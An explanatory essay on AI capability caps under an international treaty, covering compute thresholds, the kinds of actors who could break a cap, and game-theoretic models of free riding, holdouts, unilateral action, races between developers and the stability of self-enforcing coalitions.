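# AI capability caps with many actors: free riders, holdouts and open-weight models

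## What is a capability cap, and who could break one?

A capability cap is an agreement not to build artificial intelligence (AI) systems above a stated level of ability, called the ceiling. One possible cap would forbid any system that performs above human-expert level across most intellectual work. It would ban a single system able to replace lawyers, engineers and research scientists, but allow a program that only translates text or reads X-rays, however good it became.

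People who propose caps mostly want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group concerned with extinction risk from AI, drafted a full treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They argue that nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligence pursue the goals its makers intend, and that a halt would also hold off other dangers, including mass unemployment and wars over a sudden military advantage. Aguirre, in *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), also wants governments to prevent superintelligence, and to favour AI tools that remain under human control. Both are only proposals, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for theirs does not exist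 yet.

### Why proposals limit computing power instead of ability

The main reason not to limit ability itself, given in MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, is that developers learn what a system can do only after they have trained it, and by then it may be impossible to contain. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluators testing a system's abilities can look only for dangers they have thought of. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that a small change in the wording of a test can also shift its result considerably. A government accused of breaking an ability limit would therefore have many grounds to dispute the finding.

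Most proposals therefore use training compute as a stand-in for capability. Training compute is the amount of calculation a developer uses to set a system's internal parameters. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps. The numbers are so large that proposals write them as powers of ten, so 10^25 FLOP is ten times 10^24. A compute threshold is a limit stated in FLOP or in the size of a cluster of chips. Regulating compute has practical advantages. More compute has generally produced more capable systems, developers can estimate it before a training run begins, and inspectors can check it because the chips are physical, scarce and expensive. Aguirre contrasts chips with software, which anyone can copy at almost no cost and send across a border.

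Governments have already used such thresholds to impose extra duties on developers, who can carry on after crossing them, whereas a cap would require developers to stop. As Scholefield and colleagues recount, the European Union's AI Act classes general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk, and a 2023 order by President Biden, since rescinded, required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

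Aguirre calls compute a proxy for capability, which is in turn a proxy for risk, and both proxies can be inaccurate. Better training methods, known as algorithmic progress, reduce the compute needed for a given ability. MIRI uses an estimate of about threefold a year, but adds that more recent data point to a faster decline. Even at the threefold rate, an ability that takes 10^27 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over six years. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold on its own.

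A simple count can also miss some compute. Developers can use more compute to train a finished system further or to let it calculate for longer before it answers, and researchers understand how this affects ability much less well than they understand the effect of the initial training. A developer might also split one large run into many small ones that each stay below the limit, which Al Ramiah and colleagues consider a weakness of limits built into individual chips.

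The proposals offer two remedies for algorithmic progress. Al Ramiah and colleagues would have a panel of experts lower the threshold whenever broad tests show that a model has reached a given performance with less compute than before. Ability tests would then be used to adjust the limit rather than to define it. Scher and colleagues would go further and restrict research into better training methods. The drawbacks are that a falling threshold brings ever more ordinary hardware under supervision, and a research ban requires governments to monitor the work of several thousand people, perhaps tens of thousands.

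### How low a limit, and how many could break it?

Drafts of a compute cap go back to 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) put the idea into treaty form. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) called for a limit of 10^24 FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT. The limits in later proposals range over a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements, four of which give figures. One of the four is *A Narrow Path* (Miotti, Bilge and colleagues, 2024), a plan for preventing superintelligence for twenty years. In the table, an H100-equivalent is a unit of computing hardware equal to one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, and FLOP/s measures speed of calculation.

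| Proposal | Ban on training above | Lower threshold | Duty above the lower threshold | Limit on speed or cluster size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | advance approval and monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none given | none given | none given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | licence | 10^19 FLOP/s |
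| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | report to a regulator | 10^20 FLOP/s |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Koopmanschap and Barten read Al Ramiah and colleagues as proposing a ban at 10^25, but the original text gives that figure as an example of an initial ceiling that brings closer scrutiny. Aguirre counts all the compute that goes into a system's output, including the compute used to run the system, so his 10^27 limit is somewhat tighter than the same limit on training alone.

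How many actors could break the limit depends largely on how high it is set. MIRI estimates that a 10^24 FLOP training run would cost around a million dollars and take 16 H100 chips 730 days. By the same arithmetic, 1,000 of these chips would finish it in twelve days. A 10^27 FLOP run would cost about a billion dollars and take 100,000 chips about four months.

Chip ownership figures give a rough sense of how many more actors could break a low limit than a high one. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a count by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Smaller companies and unknown owners hold about 3.4 million of them. If each chip were worth one H100, those 3.4 million could make up at most some 3,400 clusters of 1,000 chips, or 34 clusters of 100,000. Real ownership is much less evenly divided, so neither figure is an estimate of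 the number of potential violators.

A low limit increases the number of actors who can break the rule, but not the number who can build what the rule is meant to prevent. A start-up that spent two million dollars on a training run of 2 × 10^24 FLOP would violate Scher and colleagues' draft, but would probably produce a model no more dangerous than those already available. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI deliberately set the limit below the frontier because nobody knows how much compute superintelligence requires, and the gap between the limit and the danger point serves as a safety margin.

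Few actors can exceed a high compute limit, and a run large enough to do so is hard to hide, but every developer may lawfully train up to just below it. If a dangerous system turns out to need only 10^26 FLOP, a cap at 10^27 fails without anyone breaking it. Safety therefore depends on how many actors can reach the capability ceiling, and that number grows as long as training methods improve, wherever the legal threshold is set.

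### Five kinds of actor

A treaty binds the states that join it, and those states bind everyone else through their own laws. Aguirre writes that governments have to stop companies, and that agreements between governments have to stop governments. He adds that a ban in only one country achieves little, because developers can usually avoid it by moving. A treaty's reach therefore depends on who the actor is and where it works.

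Leading companies, the developers at or near the frontier, are the easiest to bring under a cap. They cannot sign a treaty, but they have known owners, large data centres and a government with power over them. If that government joins the treaty and enforces its own law, the cap binds them. The weak point is that the companies with most to lose are also well placed to lobby against the law.

The states that host those companies, above all the United States and China, can bind themselves to a cap directly, but no higher authority can force them to. They could also break a cap themselves by running secret projects on their own chips. Scher and colleagues doubt that large secret state facilities exist today, but expect the temptation to build them to grow as governments recognise how superintelligence would affect the balance of power. Their draft agreement gives the United States and China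 the first seats on its governing council.

A follower is a developer below the ceiling that is moving towards it. It may be a smaller company in the same country as a leader, bound by the same national law, or a laboratory in a country that has signed nothing. Negotiators can easily overlook followers when deciding who should be party to an agreement, because followers pose no threat on the day it is signed. But they can reach the ceiling just by continuing what they are already doing, and how long that would take is an empirical question.

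Some states hold or make advanced chips but have no leading developer. They could sign a treaty and be bound by it like any other state. If they stay out, they can host developers who want to leave a member country, or demand concessions in return for joining. Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of the most advanced processors, but Taiwan is not a member of the United Nations and most governments do not recognise it as a state, so a treaty that depends on its cooperation might have no ordinary way to admit it as a party.

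Non-state and open-source groups, from volunteer collectives to criminal organisations, are the hardest to bind. They don't sign international agreements, and only a government with their members or hardware in its territory can enforce a cap on them, if it knows about them and is willing to act. They rarely have the chips for a large training run, but many can start from an open-weight model, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify it. Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training of existing models, a tenth of their main limit. Enforcing that limit on a group with no fixed location still depends on finding its chips.

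### Refusing to join, and joining to cheat

A cap can fail through non-compliance, when a member secretly builds above the ceiling, or through non-participation, when a state that never signed does so without breaking any promise. The two problems call for different tools. Against cheating, Scher and colleagues rely on verification: inspectors in data centres, registers of chips, interviews with researchers, and protection for whistleblowers. Inspection is of little use against a country that refuses inspectors and builds in the open. For states outside the agreement, Scher and colleagues propose export controls on chips and chip-making machines, then diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and, as a last resort, action to disrupt a project.

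Most of the technical work so far concerns compliance. Koopmanschap and Barten found that the eight proposals focus on keeping supervised facilities within the rules, and pay less attention to new chips that escape supervision or hidden chips that were never supervised. An actor can also move from one category to the other. A member may withdraw after giving notice, as treaties commonly allow, and then lawfully do what it would previously have had to do in secret.

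Three terms for actors that do not restrain themselves are easy to confuse. An outsider is any actor not bound by the agreement, including one that nobody asked to join or that cannot be bound, such as a group with no government behind it. A holdout is an actor that could join but refuses. A free rider benefits from the safety that others' restraint provides without restraining itself. Some holdouts are free riders, and so are members that cheat. A holdout may also refuse because it wants a better offer or rejects the aim altogether.

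A holdout's motive determines what might change its mind. A free rider believes superintelligence is dangerous and wants the cap to exist, but would like others to accept the limits. Members can therefore try to make joining more attractive than staying out. A free rider also has a reason to stay below the cap, because exceeding it would end the safety it enjoys. A government that thinks superintelligence is safe, or that expects to control the first one, has no such reason to want the cap to survive, and it sees the members' restraint as a chance to get ahead. Members can't win it over with a share in the safety, so they would have to persuade it, offer it something else, or pressure it.

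Scher and colleagues expect reluctant governments to sign once they understand the risk better. They also propose offering benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure, and imposing sanctions where those fail. They think a coalition led by the United States and China could draw in nearly every other state. This forecast is based on the two countries' influence rather than on any trial of the method, and it assumes that both countries are themselves convinced of the risk.

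The same paper keeps the governing council small because an agreement is easier to adjust when few parties have to consent. It also says that without global enforcement, the next closest developer would undo a deal between the United States and China, probably within a couple of years. The central difficulty is that a cap governed by a few parties still has to hold for every developer able to exceed it. Two actors can watch each other closely, and each can answer a violation by resuming its own work. The question is how this changes when ten or fifty actors can reach the ceiling.

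## Does restraint get harder as the number of actors grows?

Restraint can get easier or harder as the number of actors grows. In the simplest model of governments that deal with each other year after year, a large group can hold back more easily than a pair. But a larger group is more likely to include a government that breaks the rule by accident or misjudgement, and extra competitors can speed up a race.

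### Repeated dealings

Suppose N actors decide in each period whether to stay below the ceiling. An actor that holds back loses c, in profit or military advantage, and gives a benefit b to every actor, itself included. If all of them hold back, each gets Nb − c. If one actor builds while the rest hold back, it gets (N − 1)b, which is c − b more. So if c is larger than b, an actor gains by breaching the ceiling in any single period, even though every actor prefers full restraint to none as long as Nb exceeds c.

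The prospect of later periods can change this. Suppose any breach ends cooperation for good, so that everyone gets zero from the next period on. The discount factor, δ, is the weight an actor gives to a payoff one period away: at δ = 0.9, a hundred dollars next period counts as much as ninety now. A breach brings (N − 1)b once. Continued restraint brings Nb − c in every period, which is worth (Nb − c)/(1 − δ) today. Restraint is at least as good as a breach when

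δ ≥ (c − b)/((N − 1)b).

The numerator is the gain from one period of cheating, and the denominator is the benefit an actor receives from everyone else's restraint. If the fraction is low, even impatient actors will hold back. The effect of a larger N on the fraction depends on how b changes as actors join, as these figures for c = 0.6 show.

| Number of actors | Lowest δ if b stays at 0.5 | Lowest δ if b = 1/N |
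|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.59 |

With b fixed, each newcomer's restraint benefits everyone as much as a founding member's. Each member therefore loses more if a large group collapses than if a small one does, so restraint becomes easier as the group grows. Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, reached the same conclusion in a more general setting, where the discount factor needed for cooperation falls towards zero as the group grows.

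In the right-hand column, the total benefit B is fixed at 1, and each actor's restraint supplies an equal share of it (b = B/N). Restraint gets harder as N rises because each actor contributes less safety but gives up just as much. Most of the increase in the requirement comes when N is small. Going from two actors to three doubles it, while going from ten to thirty hardly changes it, and it never exceeds c/B.

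Either column could describe AI. If each laboratory near the ceiling adds a separate risk of disaster, stopping another laboratory removes another risk, and b stays roughly fixed. If ten laboratories just divide up the chips and researchers that two used to have, the total danger may be no larger than before, and each laboratory's restraint removes a smaller part of it.

The formula holds only if everyone sees a breach at once and responds. A "period" is the time the others take to react. An actor that discounts the future by 10% a year has a δ of 0.9 if they react within a year, 0.59 if they take five years and 0.53 if they take six. In the right-hand column, ten actors could tolerate a delay of five years but not six, whereas two could tolerate fifteen. These figures leave out the possibility that a breach wins the contest outright. The threat of punishment won't deter even a patient actor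 if it expects to gain a decisive lead before anyone can respond.

Poor observation can also make group size matter in a different way. Wang and Zudenkova (2014), in *A Rationale for Non-Monotonic Group-Size Effect in Repeated Provision of Public Goods*, model a group in which one contribution supplies everyone. Each member can contribute only some of the time, and members can see whether the good was provided but not who provided it. Shirking therefore triggers punishment only if nobody else could contribute. If each member can contribute half the time, that happens half the time in a pair but only about one time in 500 in a group of ten. Larger groups also have an advantage, because a member who can't contribute next time has more people to rely on. Over a range of values, this advantage outweighs the temptation to shirk in small groups but not in large ones. The result applies only partly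 to a cap, because other actors' restraint does not hide a breach the way another member's contribution hides shirking.

The experimental evidence that Wang and Zudenkova review is mixed. In one set of experiments, people contributed more in groups of ten than in groups of four, but no more in groups of 100 than in groups of 40. An earlier survey reported more free riding in larger groups. When an outside event shrank the group of contributors to Chinese Wikipedia, those who remained contributed less on average. All of these people had far less to lose than an actor giving up a leading AI programme.

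Pecorino and Temimi (2007), in *Public good provision in a repeated game*, modeled firms that lobby together for tariffs and found that adding a small fixed cost of participation means cooperation must break down in large groups. In a variant where members used the shared good directly, cooperation could survive. For a cap, the costs of participation would include staff, reporting and inspections.

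The hardest assumption to defend is that everyone would carry out the collapse, including the actors it hurts. Barrett points out in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that governments often renegotiate treaties, which can make full cooperation impossible to sustain among three or more players. Because a would-be violator can expect forgiveness, the favourable figures for large groups are a best case.

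### The chance that somebody breaks the cap

An actor can also break a cap without weighing the consequences in this way. A new government may reverse its predecessor's policy, or a company may lose track of what one of its teams is training. If each of n actors independently breaks the cap with probability p, the chance that all of them keep it is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one breach is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At p = 5%, the chance of at least one breach is about 10% for two actors, 40% for ten and 79% for thirty. To keep it at 10%, each of ten actors would need a breach probability of about 1%, and each of thirty about 0.35%.

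The risk of a breach also grows with time. If each actor has a 5% chance of a breach per year, two actors have a 64% chance of at least one breach within ten years, the same as twenty actors in a single year. Keeping membership small therefore makes the risk build up more slowly but does not stop it.

The actors' decisions may not be independent, which could make the chance of at least one breach lower or higher. For a given p, it is lower if actors respond to the same events, such as a false report of a secret project, because they will then tend to break the cap together. If all ten always acted as one, the chance would be 5% rather than 40%. The chance is higher if actors are most tempted when the others are holding back, since a lead is worth most then. Breaches would tend to occur one at a time, and the chance of at least one could approach the sum of the separate probabilities, which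 is 50% for ten actors.

Each actor's probability p may also rise with n. A government that is confident about one rival may be much less confident about nine, and may start a secret programme as insurance. If so, the formula with a constant p understates the danger.

Real actors also differ in reliability. If nine actors each have a 1% chance of a breach and a tenth has a 30% chance, the chance of at least one breach is 36%. Without the tenth actor, it would be under 9%. Examining the least reliable actors can therefore be more informative than counting all of them. Where a count is useful, it should cover the actors able to reach the capability ceiling, not everyone able to break a low compute threshold.

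### Well-meaning actors who disagree

Actors who care only about the common good can still break a cap too readily. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group in which any agent can take an action alone, and does so if it estimates that the action's value to everyone is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the true value is negative, an agent still acts when its error is large enough to make its estimate positive. The more agents there are, the more likely it is that at least one makes such an error.

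If an action's true value is −1 and the errors in agents' estimates follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each agent has a 16% chance of wrongly judging the action beneficial. The chance that at least one agent acts is about 50% with four agents and 82% with ten. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased towards action, because the most optimistic agent determines whether the action is taken, and the highest of many estimates is usually too high. Under a cap, one laboratory might train a system above the ceiling because it believes it has solved the safety problem.

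Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the history of nuclear weapons. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and all four kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, thought the secrecy was harmful, so they worked out the mechanism and published it.

They propose three kinds of remedy:

- Agents can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This often leaves some disagreement, and sharing the evidence may itself be dangerous.
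- An agent can ask what the action is probably worth given that everyone else judged it harmful, and demand a more favourable estimate before going ahead. If true values and errors both vary with a standard deviation of 1, the best threshold is 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four, rather than zero.
- Agents can keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, an institution or a majority vote. American microbiologists did something similar in 1974, when they suspended research on recombinant DNA until a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines the following year.

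National law is a weak remedy for an international problem. As Bostrom and colleagues note, if every scientist defers to a national government, the governments then face the same problem the scientists did, and the most optimistic government is the most likely to allow the work. They also consider a country that wants to vote on a joint decision but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Their remedies help with actors that would accept being outvoted, but a determined holdout would not accept it.

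The same reasoning applies to vetoes. When an action needs everyone's consent, the party with the most pessimistic estimate can block it, so a worthwhile agreement can fail because one party misjudges it. A cap that takes effect only after every capable state ratifies it would have this weakness.

An obvious objection to deferring to the majority is that much progress has come from people who ignored it. Bostrom and colleagues raise this objection themselves, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed doing so. They say only that it is unclear whether conformity would have done better, and that people may remember successful mavericks more than failed ones. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online critique, overstates this as a concession that history does not support their principle.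 The objection also has less force where an error is permanent, because past successes are little reassurance if a single failure would rule out any further attempts.

For AI, a better reason to doubt the 82% figure is that laboratories' errors are unlikely to be independent. Leading laboratories read the same research and hire from the same pool of people, so ten of them do not make ten separate judgements. This makes it less likely that one laboratory will make a mistake alone, but if they all made the same mistake, none would object.

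### Races between developers

Developers in a race also have a motive to take risks they recognise. The standard model is from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

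If no team knows anyone's capability, each of the n teams has a 1/n chance of winning. A small cut in safety raises a team's chance by an amount that does not depend on n. The added risk of disaster counts against the team only if it wins, which is less likely when there are more teams. Each team therefore chooses full safety if μ/(en) is at least 1. Otherwise it chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), which falls as n grows, and the risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

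The effect of adding teams depends on what the teams know. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with enmity set to 0.5. At μ = 1, a team with no skill could match the most skilled team by dropping all precautions. At μ = 5, skill matters much more than dropping precautions.

| What each team knows | μ = 1, two teams | μ = 1, five teams | μ = 5, two teams | μ = 5, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
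| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 56% | 72% | 3.0% | 1.3% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 9.7% | 22% |

When teams know everyone's capability, the leader only has to move fast enough to stay ahead of the second team. Extra teams narrow the gap between first and second, so the leader takes more risk. When each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the risks. At μ = 5, adding teams lowers the risk from 3.0% to 1.3%, because the winner is more likely to be strong enough to be careful. This is the only case in the model where more competitors make the outcome safer.

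The model also suggests that ignorance is safest, which would be a problem for a cap that relies on inspection. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* qualifies this result. Rivals who learn that they are far apart compete less, so information can lower the risk as well as raise it. In any case, the teams that Armstrong and colleagues study cannot stop and can choose only how carefully to race, whereas inspection under a cap shows whether others have stopped.

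It is also unclear whether teams far behind add any danger. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is weak, or only moderately hostile to the leader, does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If so, even many distant followers add little danger until they draw close. But in the experiment in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people in two-player races often chose the unsafe option even where the maximum private risk was 90%, and falling behind made them more reckless. Experimental subjects risk only small sums, so this is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that distant followers may not be cautious.

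*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race over speed, which is closer to what a cap would restrain. Laboratories decide how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Each keeps the commercial advantage of arriving early but counts only 1/N of the danger, where N is the number of laboratories. If the total hazard at a given pace doesn't depend on N, adding laboratories makes each one race harder. If each laboratory adds its own hazard, each may slow down, but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates. The result of the repeated game also depended on whether contributions were divided among the actors or fixed for each one, but here the total danger grows under both assumptions.

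In Gan's illustrative scenario, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from automating AI engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on the pace of research, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4%. If only one laboratory adopts the slower pace, its rivals slow down only partly, and the risk falls much less. The 18 months and the 75% are inputs taken from another group's worked example, so the model cannot be used to estimate how dangerous the real race is, but it is more useful for comparing restraint by one laboratory with restraint by all of them.

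At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin*, which models two firms and assumes that danger depends only on how far the leader has gone. While the risk is low compared with the profits of going further, each firm keeps going regardless of what its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop if the other stops too.

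If two firms see each other's stops immediately, both halt by a definite point, and Fudenberg and Koh argue that this extends to any number of firms. Each firm can stop knowing that the rest will see it and stop in turn, until the last one left also prefers to stop. If firms are slow to detect stops, this chain can break and the race can continue forever. Lack of trust can also break it. If each firm thinks its rival is too likely to be a type that never stops, every equilibrium of the model ends in disaster. Fudenberg and Koh analyse trust only for two firms, but a larger group would need more of it. An actor that is 90% sure of each of nine rivals' willingness to stop, independently of the others, is only 39% sure that all nine are willing.

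Even two firms in good conditions may fail to hold back. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a way for evenly matched firms to pause whenever their systems are slightly too capable to be safe. But racing remains an equilibrium for the same firms, even when safety research advances almost as fast as development can. Most of these later models have only two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) defends that choice as a fair picture of the United States and China, but notes that companies and smaller states may also be in the race.

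### Does one breach undo everything?

The effect of the number of actors also depends on how their efforts combine. Public goods are benefits that everyone enjoys whether or not they helped provide them, and economists distinguish three types. In the first, every contribution adds to the total, as when countries cut carbon emissions. With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for everyone, as with a sea wall that each household maintains in front of its own land. With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts, as when one country deflects an asteroid. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, by Harrison and Hirshleifer, reports experiments in which people free rode least with weakest-link goods and most with best-shot goods.

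A cap is a weakest-link good if one system above the ceiling is enough to cause the catastrophe. Fudenberg and Koh assume something close to this, since only the leading firm's level affects the danger in their model. But a forbidden system might turn out to be harmless, and a cap is closer to the weakest-link case the more dangerous each system is. If each system had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others, one would bring a 20% risk, two 36% and ten 89%. Persuading some of the ten developers to hold back would then be worthwhile even if others refused. If each system had a 90% chance, the first would bring a 90% risk and the other nine together could add at most ten percentage points.

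Partial restraint may also delay the crossing of the ceiling. Suppose four developers would reach it after one, two, five and ten years. If the fastest stops, somebody crosses the ceiling after two years instead of one. If the two fastest stop, it takes five years, and if the three fastest stop, ten. If only the second-fastest stops, there is no delay, because the fastest still arrives after one year. The length of the delay therefore depends on which developers stop, as well as how many, and on how far behind the others are.

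In the pure weakest-link case, restraint again costs c, but everyone receives the full benefit B only if all N actors hold back, and nobody receives anything otherwise. An actor that expects the rest to hold back gets B − c by joining them and zero by building, so it joins if B exceeds c. An actor that expects even one breach gets −c by holding back and zero by building, so it builds. This all-or-none game therefore has two stable outcomes, one where everyone restrains and one where no one does. *One bad apple spoils the barrel*, an experimental study with groups of ten, cites Barrett for the general version of this logic, that contributing more than the least generous member achieves nothing.

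Actors can't free ride in this game, because a single breach removes the safety they would have enjoyed. With B = 1, c = 0.6 and ten actors, an actor that breaks ranks gets 0.9 when efforts add up but zero when safety depends on the weakest link. Actors may still break ranks if they doubt each other. An actor should hold back only if it thinks there is at least a 60% chance that all the others will. With one rival, it needs to be 60% sure of that rival. If rivals act independently, it needs to be about 94% sure of each when there are nine, and about 98% sure when there are twenty-nine. Harrison and Hirshleifer's subjects took turns, so those who moved later could see what others had done, which removes much of this doubt. Governments that could see each other stop would have a similar advantage.

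One actor for whom B is smaller than c, such as a holdout that rejects the cap's aim, is enough to prevent the good outcome. It would build even if it were certain that everyone else would refrain, and its rivals would then have no reason to hold back either. If partial restraint still gains useful time, the others need not give up when one actor refuses, but each of them again has a reason to free ride by leaving restraint to the rest.

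## How large a group will restrain itself without an enforcer?

No higher authority can force governments to keep a cap, so each member has to prefer keeping it to leaving. Economists have worked out how large such a self-enforcing group can get, mostly for treaties on shared environmental problems such as climate change. In their standard model, the group is usually small, and it tends to be smallest where joint restraint would help most. Both results depend on assumptions that other economists dispute and that only partly fit AI.

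### Two conditions for a stable group

In the standard two-stage model, each actor first decides whether to join the group. Members then choose the actions that maximize their joint payoff, while each outsider maximizes its own. A group is stable if no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining.

Suppose ten equal actors can each build or hold back. An actor that holds back loses 7 and gives a benefit of 2 to each of the ten, itself included. An actor that holds back alone gets 2 − 7 = −5, so nobody does it alone. If a group of k actors holds back, each member gets 2k − 7 and each outsider gets 2k. Members gain only if k is larger than 7/2, so the group needs at least four members. With four, each member gets 8 − 7 = 1, and each of the six outsiders gets 8.

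This group meets both conditions:

- If one member left, the other three would get 6 − 7 = −1 each by holding back, so they would return to building. The leaver would get 0 instead of 1, so it stays.
- If an outsider joined, it would get 10 − 7 = 3 instead of 8, so it stays out.

Larger groups fail the first condition. A member of a group of five gets 3 but would get 8 by leaving, because the other four would keep restraining themselves. Even when all ten have joined, a member can raise its payoff from 13 to 18 by leaving. In the stable outcome, the four members get 1 each and the six outsiders get 8 each, for a total gain of 52, compared with 130 if all ten joined.

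The example follows the linear model in Barrett's *A Theory of International Cooperation* (1998), which also shows which actors join. Every actor would rather stay out while others join, but would join if the group were otherwise one member short. If the ten decide in turn, the first six refuse and the last four have to join. An actor that can commit early to staying out therefore has an advantage.

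Better inspection would not enlarge the group. Barrett assumes that every member keeps its promises, and the limit is still four because outsiders don't want to join. He adds that any threat strong enough to stop a member from leaving also stops it from cheating, since cheating does no more harm than leaving. That holds only if the others can see the cheating. A member of the group of four that secretly resumed building would get 6 instead of 1 until the other three noticed, so a cap still needs inspection to keep its four members.

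### Why the largest gains go with small groups

The table keeps the benefit at 2 and changes only the cost of holding back.

| Cost of holding back | Total gain if all ten join | Size of stable group | Total gain with stable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 170 | 2 | 34 |
| 7 | 130 | 4 | 52 |
| 11 | 90 | 6 | 54 |
| 15 | 50 | 8 | 40 |
| 19 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All ten join only in the last row, where each gains just 1. A member stays only if the others would stop holding back without it. When the cost is 3, two members are enough to make restraint worthwhile, so a third could leave and the other two would continue to hold back. When the cost is 19, even nine members would lose by holding back, so each of the ten knows that leaving would end the agreement.

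Lowering the cost of restraint can therefore backfire in this model, as Karp and Simon (2012) point out in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*. If the cost falls from 7 to 5, the stable group shrinks from four members to three and the total gain drops from 52 to 45.

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) is the best-known source for these results and uses two models. The first jointly determines how many countries join, what they agree to and what the outsiders do. The second is an infinitely repeated game in which countries can renegotiate. In both, a treaty can achieve little more than no treaty would when many countries share the resource.

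A report for the FAO, the United Nations food and agriculture agency, gives a numerical version of the first model. Ten countries choose how far to cut a shared pollutant. Without a treaty they gain 38,000 between them, and with full cooperation they would gain 200,000. The stable treaty has three members and raises the total to 57,200, achieving about 12% of the possible improvement. A fourth country would get 5,600 by joining and 6,200 by staying out. With these cost and benefit curves, the stable treaty has three members whether there are ten countries or two hundred. When many countries share a problem, a single departure does little harm to the remaining members, so they have little reason to respond strongly to it.

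### Why a large group forgives

Repeated dealings seem to let a group restrain itself without an enforcer, because the threat to end cooperation for good can deter patient actors from a breach. With the FAO report's curves, a discount factor of 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation among any number of countries.

The difficulty is that a cheat could expect forgiveness. In the ten-actor example, a breach would leave all ten with zero in every later period, including the nine that did nothing wrong, but they could get 13 each by starting again.

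Barrett's 1998 paper therefore looks for a milder punishment that the others would carry out. In the one he studies, the cheat has to hold back while everyone else builds, for as many periods as it cheated. If one of the ten cheats once, it gets 18 in that period and −5 in the next, a total of 13, whereas it would have got 26 by complying. This would easily deter it, but the other nine would not carry out the punishment, because each would get only the 2 that comes from the cheat's restraint, while forgiving the cheat would return them to 13 immediately.

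A group of four would punish, because each of the other three gets 2 from punishing and only 1 from forgiving. In a group of five, each gets 3 from forgiving, so they forgive. The limit is four, as in the membership model. Having only some members punish doesn't raise the limit, because the members still restraining themselves would lose from the punishment and prefer to forgive.

In general, the largest group that can sustain full restraint is (b + c)/b, rounded down, where c is the cost of holding back and b is the benefit to each actor. In one of Barrett's examples, the cost is 4 and the benefit is 3, and even three countries are too many. In another, the cost is 149 and the benefit is 1, and 150 countries can cooperate fully, though each gains only 1.

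The FAO report finds a similar pattern in a model of rich countries that pay to conserve biological diversity in poorer ones. In one case, full cooperation among twenty donors would add 1,823 to their total gains, but at most three donors could sustain it. In another, it would add only 0.2, and up to 23 donors could sustain it. The pattern has exceptions, since some cases with fairly small gains allow no cooperation at all. These calculations also show only the group size above which full cooperation fails. A larger group might still cooperate partially, but the repeated model does not predict how much.

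### How far the result can be trusted

The average international environmental agreement has 25 member countries, according to Harstad's *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*. This is weak evidence against Barrett's theory, because a treaty can attract many countries by requiring little more than they would have done anyway. *Barrett's paradox of cooperation*, by Finus, Furini and Rohrer, offers a full proof of his result thirty years after he published it. Most of the dispute is about his assumptions.

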